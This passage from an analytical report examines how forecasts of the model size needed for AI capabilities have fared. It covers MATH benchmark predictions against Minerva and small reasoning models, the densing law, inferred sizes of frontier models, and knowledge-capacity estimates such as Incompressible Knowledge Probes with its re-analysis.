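In the largest model, the additional training added about 25 points and voting about 17. These figures do not separate out the effect of written steps. The 540-billion-parameter model was trained on 26 billion more tokens, only about 3% of the number already used to train PaLM. On the 2021 trend line, a gain of 25 points would have required a model 10^19 times larger. Voting required no extra training but much more computation in use, since the largest model generated 64 solutions to each problem and the smaller two generated 256.

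The 62-billion-parameter model also passed 40%, with about 24 orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the forecast.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked whether Minerva had simply memorised the answers. They searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high agreement, and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems and saw no clear drop in accuracy. The test marks only final answers, so some answers counted as correct came from faulty reasoning. They estimated that these made up 8% of the 62-billion-parameter model's correct single answers, and 30% on the hardest problems, which is too few to make the forecast right.

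The 62-billion-parameter model also got at least one correct answer in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems. After removing cases with faulty reasoning, Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the figure was still above 68%. So the model could solve many problems it usually got wrong, which left a lot of room for improvement without making it larger.

### What professional forecasters expected

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of MATH, commissioned predictions from forecasters on the platform Hypermind. They expected the best score to be 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the first prediction came due, nearly reaching the 2025 forecast three years early. Samotsvety, another group with a good record on AI questions, had given only about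 a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, reported that superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) in a 2022 tournament at first gave a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics and on its own correct step-by-step solutions. Steinhardt guessed that training on these solutions accounted for about 8 points of the gain, and that GPT-4's greater size and additional training data also helped. GPT-4 soon scored 84.3% with a tool for running code, but the forecasts excluded such tools because the original competitions ban calculators.

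Forecasters did better once they had seen Minerva. AI experts in the same tournament gave a median of 80% for 2024, and Steinhardt's prediction for 2023 was only slightly too high. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best score by 2025. The question resolved at 94.8%, above the gold medallist's score.

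The Hypermind forecasters were much closer than the straight-line extrapolation from model size, which gives less than 11% for a model with a trillion parameters. The forecasters could allow for new methods without knowing what those would be, whereas the extrapolation holds methods fixed.

### High scores from small models

Much smaller models have since reached similar scores. Many recent ones are reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering and often learn to do so through reinforcement learning, training that rewards correct answers. Researchers usually test them on MATH-500, a subset of 500 test problems, and the table's scores from 2025 and 2026 are for that subset.

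| Reported | Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 6.9% |
| 2022 | Minerva, majority vote | 540 billion | 50.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, further trained | Not published | 69.6% |
| 2025 | STILL-3-1.5B-Preview | 1.5 billion | 84.4% |
| 2025 | FastCuRL-1.5B-Preview | 1.5 billion | 88.0% |
| 2026 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 72.0% |
| 2026 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 92.6% |

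The two scores from 2025 come from *Enhancing Math Reasoning in Small-sized LLMs via Preview Difficulty-Aware Intervention*. That paper's own model scored 89.2%, about thirteen times the score of the GPT-2 model with the same number of parameters. The two scores from 2026 come from *From Abstract to Contextual*.

Small models have also done well on harder problems. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) introduces VibeThinker-1.5B, which scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME and 74.4% on the 2025 AIME. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 11.7% on the 2024 AIME in tests reported in *From Abstract to Contextual*. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* presents VibeThinker's results as a challenge to the belief that size determines reasoning ability. The evidence is strong for competition mathematics but weaker elsewhere, as VibeThinker scored only 46.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

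Size still matters somewhat. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports a MATH score of 4.8% for the version of its model with 140 million parameters, which is no better than the smallest GPT-2 model scored in 2021. Small models also vary widely. *Think Twice* (2026) compares ten of them and lists MATH-500 scores from 32.4% to 88.0%.

MATH has been public since 2021, so recent models may have been trained on some of its problems or close copies. *From Abstract to Contextual* tests for this indirectly by putting the same mathematics in a practical setting. On the rewritten problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 83.1%, down from 92.6%, and Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 44.2%, down from 66.2%. Familiar wording probably explains part of the high scores, but both models still scored above 40%.

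The parameter count also understates how much computation a reasoning model uses. The model uses its parameters once for every token it writes, so a 10,000-token solution takes about a thousand times as much computation as a 10-token answer. The GPT-2 models behind the forecast gave their answers directly, without writing out their reasoning first.

### Whether the forecast was right about size alone

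10^35 was wrong as a prediction of the size a model would need to score 40%. A more charitable reading is that Hendrycks and colleagues were describing what would happen if only model size changed, and Minerva differed in several other ways.

PaLM offers the best test of this reading, because Google trained all three sizes on general text without Minerva's additional mathematics. The smallest PaLM scored 1.5% and the largest, with 540 billion parameters, scored 8.8%. The largest model's score is close to the 10.2% that the 2021 line gives for its size, but PaLM gained about 4.1 points per tenfold increase in size, more than three times the slope in the forecast. A straight line through the smallest and largest models reaches 40% at about 3 × 10^19 parameters, and a sigmoid through them reaches it at about 4 × 10^13, or 40 trillion.

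Those are still very large models, and nobody could have trained one in 2022. PaLM's results therefore support the claim that waiting for bigger models was an impractical way to solve MATH, but not the figure of 10^35, which was too high by at least fifteen orders of magnitude even for models without special mathematical training. The test is imperfect because it relies on only three models, and they were trained on more text than GPT-2.

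Size and training also reinforced each other. Between 8 and 62 billion parameters, Minerva's single-solution score rose by 15.7 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 3.4 for PaLM. A rate of improvement measured on one kind of model can therefore be badly wrong for the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress would need new methods, but the first ones that worked were simpler than the "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" they called for. Training a model on more mathematical text, having it write out its steps, and taking a vote among its answers were enough to pass 40% accuracy.

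Researchers still make extrapolations like this one. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) estimates that mathematics, law and coding require about 10^18 parameters, and answering knowledge questions about 10^21. It counts how many times a system fails before finding a correct answer, which is a stricter standard than an average test score, so good MATH scores from small models don't directly refute it. But its estimate for mathematics is a million times the trillion parameters that the paper treats as the largest trainable size, and it assumes that the relation between size and failures stays the same over that whole range.

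## How the size needed for a given score has fallen

Developers keep reaching old scores with fewer parameters, and the small models that solve most of MATH are one example. Any estimate of the required size depends on the training methods in use when it was made, so it goes out of date as fast as those methods improve.

In 2022 Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU with 70 billion parameters. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had scored above 60% with 3.8 billion, a reduction of about 18-fold, or a halving every 5.7 months. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* starts instead from Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, which it wrongly lists as the smallest model to score above 60% in 2022. From that starting point, the reduction is 142-fold and the halving time is 3.4 months.

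### Capability density

Comparing two models at one threshold is a crude method, since the result depends on which two models one picks. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, put many models on one scale instead. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. MiniCPM-3-4B, for instance, has about 4 billion parameters but does as well as a reference model with about 12 billion, so its density, the ratio of effective size to actual size, is about 3.

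Nobody has trained reference models of every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimated the effective size in three steps.

1. They trained six small models, with between 5 million and 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a formula that gives loss from parameters and training tokens. They measured this loss only on the answers to test questions, including written reasoning steps that GPT-4o supplied.
2. Models this small do little better than guessing on the tests, so they can't show how loss relates to scores. Xiao and colleagues took larger finished models from the MiniCPM-3 family and fitted a sigmoid from loss to score.
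3. For any other model, they ran the two curves backwards, from its score to a loss and from the loss to a number of parameters. They assumed that the reference model trains on one trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open models, using MMLU, MATH, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH, and two programming tests. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density at each date fitted an exponential:

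ln ρ_max = At + B

With t in days, A is about 0.007, so the maximum density doubles roughly every 3.3 months. The researchers named this the densing law. A later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

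Density grew more slowly before the release of ChatGPT. Xiao and colleagues estimate that it doubled about every 4.7 months then, using MMLU alone so they could go back to GPT-3. They attribute the later acceleration to more investment and to the spread of good small models that researchers could build on cheaply.

### Reasons to doubt the rate

Contaminated tests are the most obvious problem. If a model's training text includes test questions or close copies, its score rises and so does its effective size. Where a tenfold increase in size adds 10 points to a score, three points from contamination double the effective size, which under the law would take three months of real progress. Xiao and colleagues excluded models with separate instruction training for this reason, but many developers now mix instruction data into the main training run, and the researchers left that problem for future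 work.

The choice of tests also matters, because three of the five cover mathematics or programming, where small models have improved fastest. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no gain over time on obscure facts among models of the same size.

The forum post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* calls the densing law suspicious, partly because it depends on tiny in-house reference models and ignores some obvious confounders. The post doesn't develop these criticisms, but the first is easy to check. The largest of the six small models was trained on at most about 50 billion tokens, so estimating its behaviour at a trillion tokens means extending the fitted formula by a factor of 20. An error in this extrapolation would affect every density, and would also distort the growth rate if the error changed with size.

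The law counts parameters, not compute, and the same post raises the possibility that developers are simply using more and more compute to train small models. The formula from Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that this explains much of the trend. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, has the same predicted loss as one with about 80 billion parameters trained on one trillion. The smaller model would therefore have a density of about 10, without any new method, if the reference models were all trained on one trillion tokens. It would also take about 50% more compute to train than the larger one.

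Zhang and colleagues held training compute fixed, and their results fit this explanation. Between mid-2024 and early 2025, the best attainable score rose on difficult mathematics but barely moved on other tests, including BBH, which Xiao and colleagues also used, and the harder successor to MMLU. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that had completed only the main training run were already close to the best attainable score on knowledge tests but well below it on mathematics, so later training could improve mathematics scores much more. However, the period is short, and noise could hide a slow improvement.

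Price data also suggest a slower rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition. If density doubled every 3.5 months, the model size needed for a given score would fall elevenfold a year. That alone would cut prices by more than the measured decline if running costs were proportional to size. Some of the difference may come from models writing longer answers, which makes each question more expensive.

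### If two trillion parameters are enough today

Suppose a model needs 2 trillion parameters to reach some score with today's methods. The table shows how many it would need later at the journal version's rate and at two slower ones. The middle rate was measured from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini. The slowest assumes that better methods make training three times as efficient each year, as Epoch's data suggest, and that the reduction in compute comes equally from using fewer parameters and fewer tokens.

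| Time to halve the size | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 190 billion | 1.6 billion | 96 parameters |
| 5.7 months | 470 billion | 25 billion | 0.9 million |
| 15 months | 1.2 trillion | 380 billion | 8 billion |

After one year, the results differ by a factor of six. One could reasonably forecast that by 2027 the size needed will have hardly changed, or that it will have fallen to about the size of GPT-3.

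The top right-hand figure is absurd, since 96 parameters can't hold the vocabulary of English, let alone the knowledge to pass an exam. The trend must therefore slow down well before then, but the measurements don't show when. They also come mostly from scores that small models can reach. The densest models Xiao and colleagues found had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, was among the best open models but not among the densest. The researchers explained that developers can't afford to optimise the training of very large models as fully. Nobody has yet measured a halving time for a score that takes trillions of parameters.

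### What takes the place of parameters

Several methods have made models smaller, and some can do so only up to a point.

**More training text** can substitute for parameters, and its effect is the easiest to calculate. The table starts with a 2-trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, then lists smaller models that would have the same loss under the 2022 formula.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
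|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 5 × 10^26 |
| 500 billion | 120 trillion | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 200 billion | 490 trillion | 6 × 10^26 |
| 100 billion | 5,400 trillion | 3 × 10^27 |
| 56 billion | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The first tenfold reduction in size takes little extra compute but twelve times as much text. Halving the model again takes eleven times more text, which is over twice the high end of Caballero and Neal's guess at how much people could collect this century. Below 56 billion parameters, no amount of text is enough to reach the same score. Training on more text can therefore explain several halvings in a row, but it can't keep halving the size indefinitely.

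In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, using either the larger model's text or the probabilities it assigns to each possible token. This can work better than training the small model for longer. Commenters on *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* suggested that this is because the larger model can give feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer.

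Shrinking models by distillation or pruning (removing the less useful parts of a network) has had mixed results. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models made in these ways with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma-2-9B had more ability for its size than its parent, which has 27 billion parameters. The others, including the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, had lost proportionally more ability than size. The researchers suspected that developers had not trained these models for long enough after shrinking them.

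Better data can reduce the size needed for a given score. After extra training on mathematical text, the version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters did better on MATH than the original PaLM, which has 540 billion, about 67 times as many. That training would have helped much less on a test of law or history.

**Reinforcement learning on reasoning** raises a model's score without changing its parameter count. According to *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, VibeThinker scored 80.3% on the 2024 AIME, while its base model scored 6.7%. Part of the gain comes from what the model learned, and part from the long solutions it learned to write.

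Longer reasoning at answer time can let a smaller model reach a given score, but each answer then takes more computation. With a majority vote over 256 solutions, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored higher on MATH than the 540-billion-parameter version did with a single solution. It used roughly 29 times as much computation per problem. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that parameter count leaves out this extra computation, and propose basing density on the computation a model uses to answer.

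Together, these methods have let strong models run on ordinary computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. The memory of a consumer graphics card limits such models to a few tens of billions of parameters.

### When the largest models shrank

Until 2023 the best models also tended to be the largest. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) traced the growth of OpenAI's models from 117 million parameters for GPT-1 to 175 billion for GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If that growth had continued, the leading models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

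Neither company had published these numbers, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. To write each token, a computer has to read from memory all the parameters the model uses for that token. A machine that reads 10 trillion bytes a second can read 200 billion one-byte parameters 50 times a second, which limits it to 50 tokens a second for one user. With a model ten times larger, the limit would be five. Developers can get more speed by spreading a model over more chips, but that raises the cost of each token, so a service that is both fast and cheap is probably running a small model.

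| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 |

Erdil then used a model of the costs of serving GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour to estimate how much smaller it would have to be to match GPT-4o's speed and price. After allowing for a profit margin, it would have to be about an eighth of the size. A very efficient operator might have been able to serve even the original GPT-4 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's speed and price without making a loss, but Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a profit, which implied a smaller model.

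Erdil said that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two. The uncertainty may be larger, because his estimate is a fraction of GPT-4's size, which is unconfirmed. GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. If GPT-4 had half the reported number of parameters, Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o would halve. Li has also objected that profit margins, the number of requests a provider handles at once, and the precision at which it stores parameters can all skew such estimates.

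The direction of the change is much more certain than the exact sizes, because some developers publish their models' parameter counts. By late 2024, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, scored better overall than the original GPT-4.

Erdil attributed the reversal mainly to demand. After ChatGPT, companies were spending so much on running models that training smaller ones for longer saved money. He also credited the 2022 scaling laws, distillation, and the growing use of long reasoning and machine-written training text. He expected models to stop shrinking, because the change of scaling laws could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump as sharply again. He gave about an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would be larger than GPT-4.

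Among open models, total size did start growing again. The largest open model Erdil mentioned was Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. By April 2026, the models in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* included Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, about four times as many as Llama 3.1. But Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters on each token, whereas most of the mixture-of-experts models in that post use only 10 to 40 billion, at most about a tenth as many.

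The evidence on closed models can't settle Erdil's forecast. The post's corrected version of Li's method, which infers size from knowledge of obscure facts, gives about 1.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5, with a 90% interval of 0.2 to 7.6 trillion, and GPT-4's reported size is well inside that interval. Li has since conceded that the method cannot yet give reliable sizes for closed models. BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Omdia that the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, but any such estimate must either exclude closed models or rely on guesses about their sizes.

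### Whether parameter count is the right variable

In April 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the race to build larger models would end. According to The Decoder, he compared it to chipmakers' old competition for higher clock speeds, which turned out to be a dead end. Chips kept improving after clock speeds levelled off, and on this view models can keep improving without more parameters.

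Under the 2022 formula, models with 200 billion and 2 trillion parameters can reach the same loss with similar amounts of training compute, so compute is a better guide than parameter count to what a model can do. A single parameter count also doesn't distinguish total from active parameters or show how long a model reasons before it answers.

But small models may get some of their ability from large ones. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. If so, the size of a small model that matches experts understates what it took to produce it, because somebody had to train the larger model first. This argument is strongest for skills a model learns by imitation, such as writing a good summary. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, reinforcement learning can improve a model without a larger one to copy.

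Size may also limit how much a model gains from longer reasoning. Erdil expected a small model to do better on a tight budget but a larger one to overtake it as the budget grew, because small models can lose track of a long text or miss the complex patterns that hard problems require.

Cost also limits how large a model can be in practice. Erdil estimated that a provider could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters on 2024 hardware for about $3,000 per million output tokens, at 10 to 20 tokens a second. That is between $110 and $220 for each hour of writing, roughly what a professional charges. He guessed that customers would get better value from models with one to ten trillion parameters that reason for longer, though he called this speculation. The guesses that followed GPT-3 fell in the same range, but Erdil was guessing the size customers would pay for, not the size the tasks might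 require.

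## Estimates from how much knowledge parameters can hold

Small models have caught up with large ones fastest in mathematics and programming, where a model can work out the answer. A model cannot work out facts such as the year a provincial museum opened, so to answer from memory it must have stored them in its parameters during training. Experts in law, medicine, history and other fields together know a vast number of such facts, so a model that matches all of these experts may need a lot of parameters just to store those facts.

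This argument gives a lower bound on size:

N ≥ F × b / c

Here F is the number of facts, b is the average information in each fact, and c is the information that one parameter can hold, with b and c in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers, so a fact with eight equally likely values holds three bits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li counts about 9 bits for a founding year, since roughly 500 years are plausible. Better training can raise c, but a parameter stored as an 8-bit number cannot hold more than 8 bits. The bound should therefore go out of date more slowly than estimates based on benchmark scores.

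### Measuring bits per parameter

Measuring c on real text is hard because nobody knows how many facts the text contains or how often each appears. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing people. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and a short biography that stated these facts in varied sentences. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on the biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people.

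They counted the information in the facts but not in the wording around them. The people attended 300 universities, for instance, so specifying one person's university takes log₂ 300, or 8.2, bits. If a trained model gives the right university a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, and the model has stored 7.2 bits.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This capacity hardly changed with a model's depth or width, or with the length and number of the facts. With 100 exposures to each fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in any wording, so one pass through a large collection of web text may include a million exposures to a famous fact. Allen-Zhu and Li also checked that the models could answer questions about the people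 after some further training, which is a stricter test than reciting the biographies.

Suppose a model has to learn about 10 million of these people.

1. The attributes of one person have about 2 × 10^14 possible combinations, which is 47.6 bits.
2. There are 160 million possible names. Recording which 10 million of them exist adds about 4 bits per person.
3. The total is 10 million × 51.6 bits, or 516 million bits.
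4. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs 258 million parameters. At 1 bit, it needs 516 million.

At 2 bits per parameter, storing the same attributes (without names) for the roughly eight billion people alive would take about 190 billion parameters, a little more than GPT-3 has.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues got a higher figure by training models on a different kind of data, random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. For example, each token from a vocabulary of 2,048 holds 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens holds 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the sequence can be encoded in 104 bits using the trained model's predictions, the model has memorised the other 600. Morris and colleagues added up the memorised bits over larger and larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

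Morris and colleagues found that their models could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so nearly all the extra precision went unused. By this measure, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 did, it can memorise about one bit for every 500 tokens. Models trained on real text memorised particular passages until they reached capacity, then retained less about each passage and relied more on general patterns.

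The result also depends on what a model has to memorise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts the same approach to random labels and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter, though it presents its measurements as what the models stored, not as upper limits. For the size of an expert-level model, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter is the most relevant because it counts facts that a model can use in an answer. The choice of figure matters fairly little, and far less than the number of facts, since going from 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter changes the bound by less than a factor of five.

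### From textbooks to Wikidata

Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together contain about 20 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, this knowledge would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be more than 100 times too low for this knowledge alone to require a trillion parameters.

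Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) give a much larger estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata in 100 passes over the data. Wikidata is a public database of about 15 billion facts, each consisting of an entity, an attribute and a value.

Most of their experiments used a table of real companies, with fields such as founding date, registered capital and legal representative. They gave a model a company and a field, and counted the fact as memorised only if the model produced the exact value. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts on which it scored at least 95%. Capacity grew linearly with model size, and a line fitted to the small models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. They then repeated the experiment with Wikidata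 and extended the fitted line to larger models.

The largest model in these experiments had 308 million parameters, not counting the table that represents its vocabulary, so reaching a trillion means extending the line by a factor of more than 3,000. The estimate, which works out at 67 parameters per fact, is also for 100 passes of training, not for the smallest model that could hold the facts. A biographical attribute in Allen-Zhu and Li's data holds about 8 bits, and a value chosen from 100 million named things holds 27. If most Wikidata facts fall in that range, 60 to 200 billion parameters could hold them at 2 bits per parameter, though long values such as catalogue numbers would raise the total.

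Training such a model would take a lot of compute. If each fact takes 20 tokens to state, 100 passes through 15 billion facts come to 30 trillion tokens, and training a trillion parameters on them takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more compute than a general model of the same size would need under the 20-token rule, even though the training data would contain only Wikidata. Lu and colleagues concluded that memorising all public facts in ordinary training is almost implausible.

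### Why models miss rare facts they have room for

At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could hold about 140 times the knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to Wikipedia and textbooks. Real models of that size still get many facts from Wikipedia wrong. The main reason seems to be that rare facts appear too few times in ordinary text and are mixed with material that isn't worth storing.

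Allen-Zhu and Li tested the second effect by mixing their biographies with junk text. When the training data contained seven junk tokens for every useful one and repeated each useful fact 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text, much as a web page carries the name of its site, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The table applies their measurements to the 14 billion bits in Wikipedia and textbooks.

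| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 7 billion |
| The same, with parameters compressed to 4 bits afterwards | 0.7 | 20 billion |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 14 billion |
| 100 exposures, seven parts junk, useful text labelled | 0.5 | 28 billion |
| 100 exposures, seven parts junk, no labels | 0.05 | 280 billion |

The same body of knowledge can therefore take 7 billion or 280 billion parameters, depending on how the developer prepares the text. If the model sees each fact 1,000 times in training, junk text raises the number of parameters needed by a factor of only 1.3.

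Lu and colleagues found further sources of waste. Their models memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes through the data, whereas developers usually train on most text only once. Facts learned later overwrote earlier ones, which is worst for facts that rarely come up again. Learning both who represents a company and which company that person represents took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts, even though each fact implies the other. The models did save capacity when two attributes of one company were closely linked, such as its type and the code for that type.

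Models can also fail to learn facts about famous subjects. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about when they began. For those with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models recalled the name 73% of the time but the year only 47%. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%. Text about a well-known bridge often repeats its name but seldom mentions the year it opened. Only 39 questions covered the best-known group, so the exact gap is uncertain.

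Given these results, a model's failure to recall facts is weaker evidence that it has too few parameters. A developer who wants a model to recall more can make it larger, but can also repeat or reword rare facts in the training data, or filter out junk.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Bojie Li (not the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu) used the argument in reverse. If recalling more facts takes more parameters, the number of facts a closed model recalls should indicate its size. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding years of institutions or the locations of minor capes and islands. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author.

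Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing ability. Each question went into the tier of the weakest landmark that answered it correctly, and questions that none of the six answered correctly went into the seventh tier.

| Tier | Landmark model | Parameters | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
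| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not published | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | – | 2.2 |

The overall score is the average of the seven tiers. In the revised version of the paper, Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models against the logarithm of their size, which ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. On this line, each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, and the score is about 40% at 10 billion parameters, 56% at 100 billion and 72% at a trillion. Size explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size, and the 90% range was about a factor of three either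 way.

The straight line is partly a result of the sorting. Each open landmark model is between 4 and 15 times the size of the one before, so a model has to grow by roughly that factor to master each new tier. The close agreement among 93 models from 19 developers is stronger evidence that size governs recall, because the sorting does not guarantee that agreement.

This method doesn't use a figure for bits per parameter. At 9 bits each, the 1,400 answers would fit in about 6,000 parameters, so a tiny model trained on them could get full marks. The score indicates size only if the questions are a fair sample of the many obscure facts a model learns from general text.

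For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. This is partly because the active counts vary too little to explain much. But controlled experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li also support using the total. In their experiments, a dense model stored only about 1.3 times as much as a 32-expert model with the same total that used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. The total count is therefore the right one for estimates based on facts, though not for estimates of training compute.

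Recall at a given size has barely improved over time. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If the densing law applied to obscure facts, the gain would have been 1.29 points a month. The interval rules out anything like a halving of the required size every few months, but not slower progress. At the top of the interval, the size needed for a given score would still fall by almost half each year.

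### The re-analysis and the revised estimates

The first version of the paper attracted attention for estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reran the analysis and found two serious problems.

The more important problem was in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted one point, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a hard tier. The paper stated that these negative scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero, which mostly helped small models because they guess more often. When negative scores were counted, the average for models with under a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models with over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. This made the fitted line of score against size steeper, with a tenfold increase in size raising the score by 0.28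 instead of 0.15. A closed model's lead over the open ones therefore corresponded to far fewer extra parameters.

Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 of the questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the ones about researchers. One question is which country Cape Simpson is in. The expected answer is Greenland, but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. In another, the expected answer for Dan Suciu's field is "programming languages", but his best-known work is on databases.

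Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the change as evidence that the method was unreliable, and did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the model's true size. Their corrected line isn't always accurate for models of known size either. It gives 0.68 trillion for Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion, though Li's original line was further off, at 3.1 trillion.

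Li replied that he had made the paper, code and data in about four days, using software agents and without outside review. He also reported that his estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty for wrong answers, the floor and the set of open models used to fit the line. Li had chosen the scoring that best fitted the open models, but a good fit can't settle which scoring is right. Benjamin and Lawrence had tried a smaller penalty that fitted those models even better but gave sizes for closed models that seemed too low.

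In the revised version, Li dropped the penalty, so the score is now close to the simple share of questions answered correctly and the floor has no effect. He also removed 89 ambiguous questions, which changed the estimates for individual leading models by less than 5%. He now gives bands for what he calls effective knowledge capacity, expressed in terms of open models of known size.

| Model | First version (trillions of parameters) | Re-analysis | Revised version |
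|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29.0) | 1.5 (0.3–8.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 (1.4–12.3) | 1.3 (0.2–7.6) | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) |
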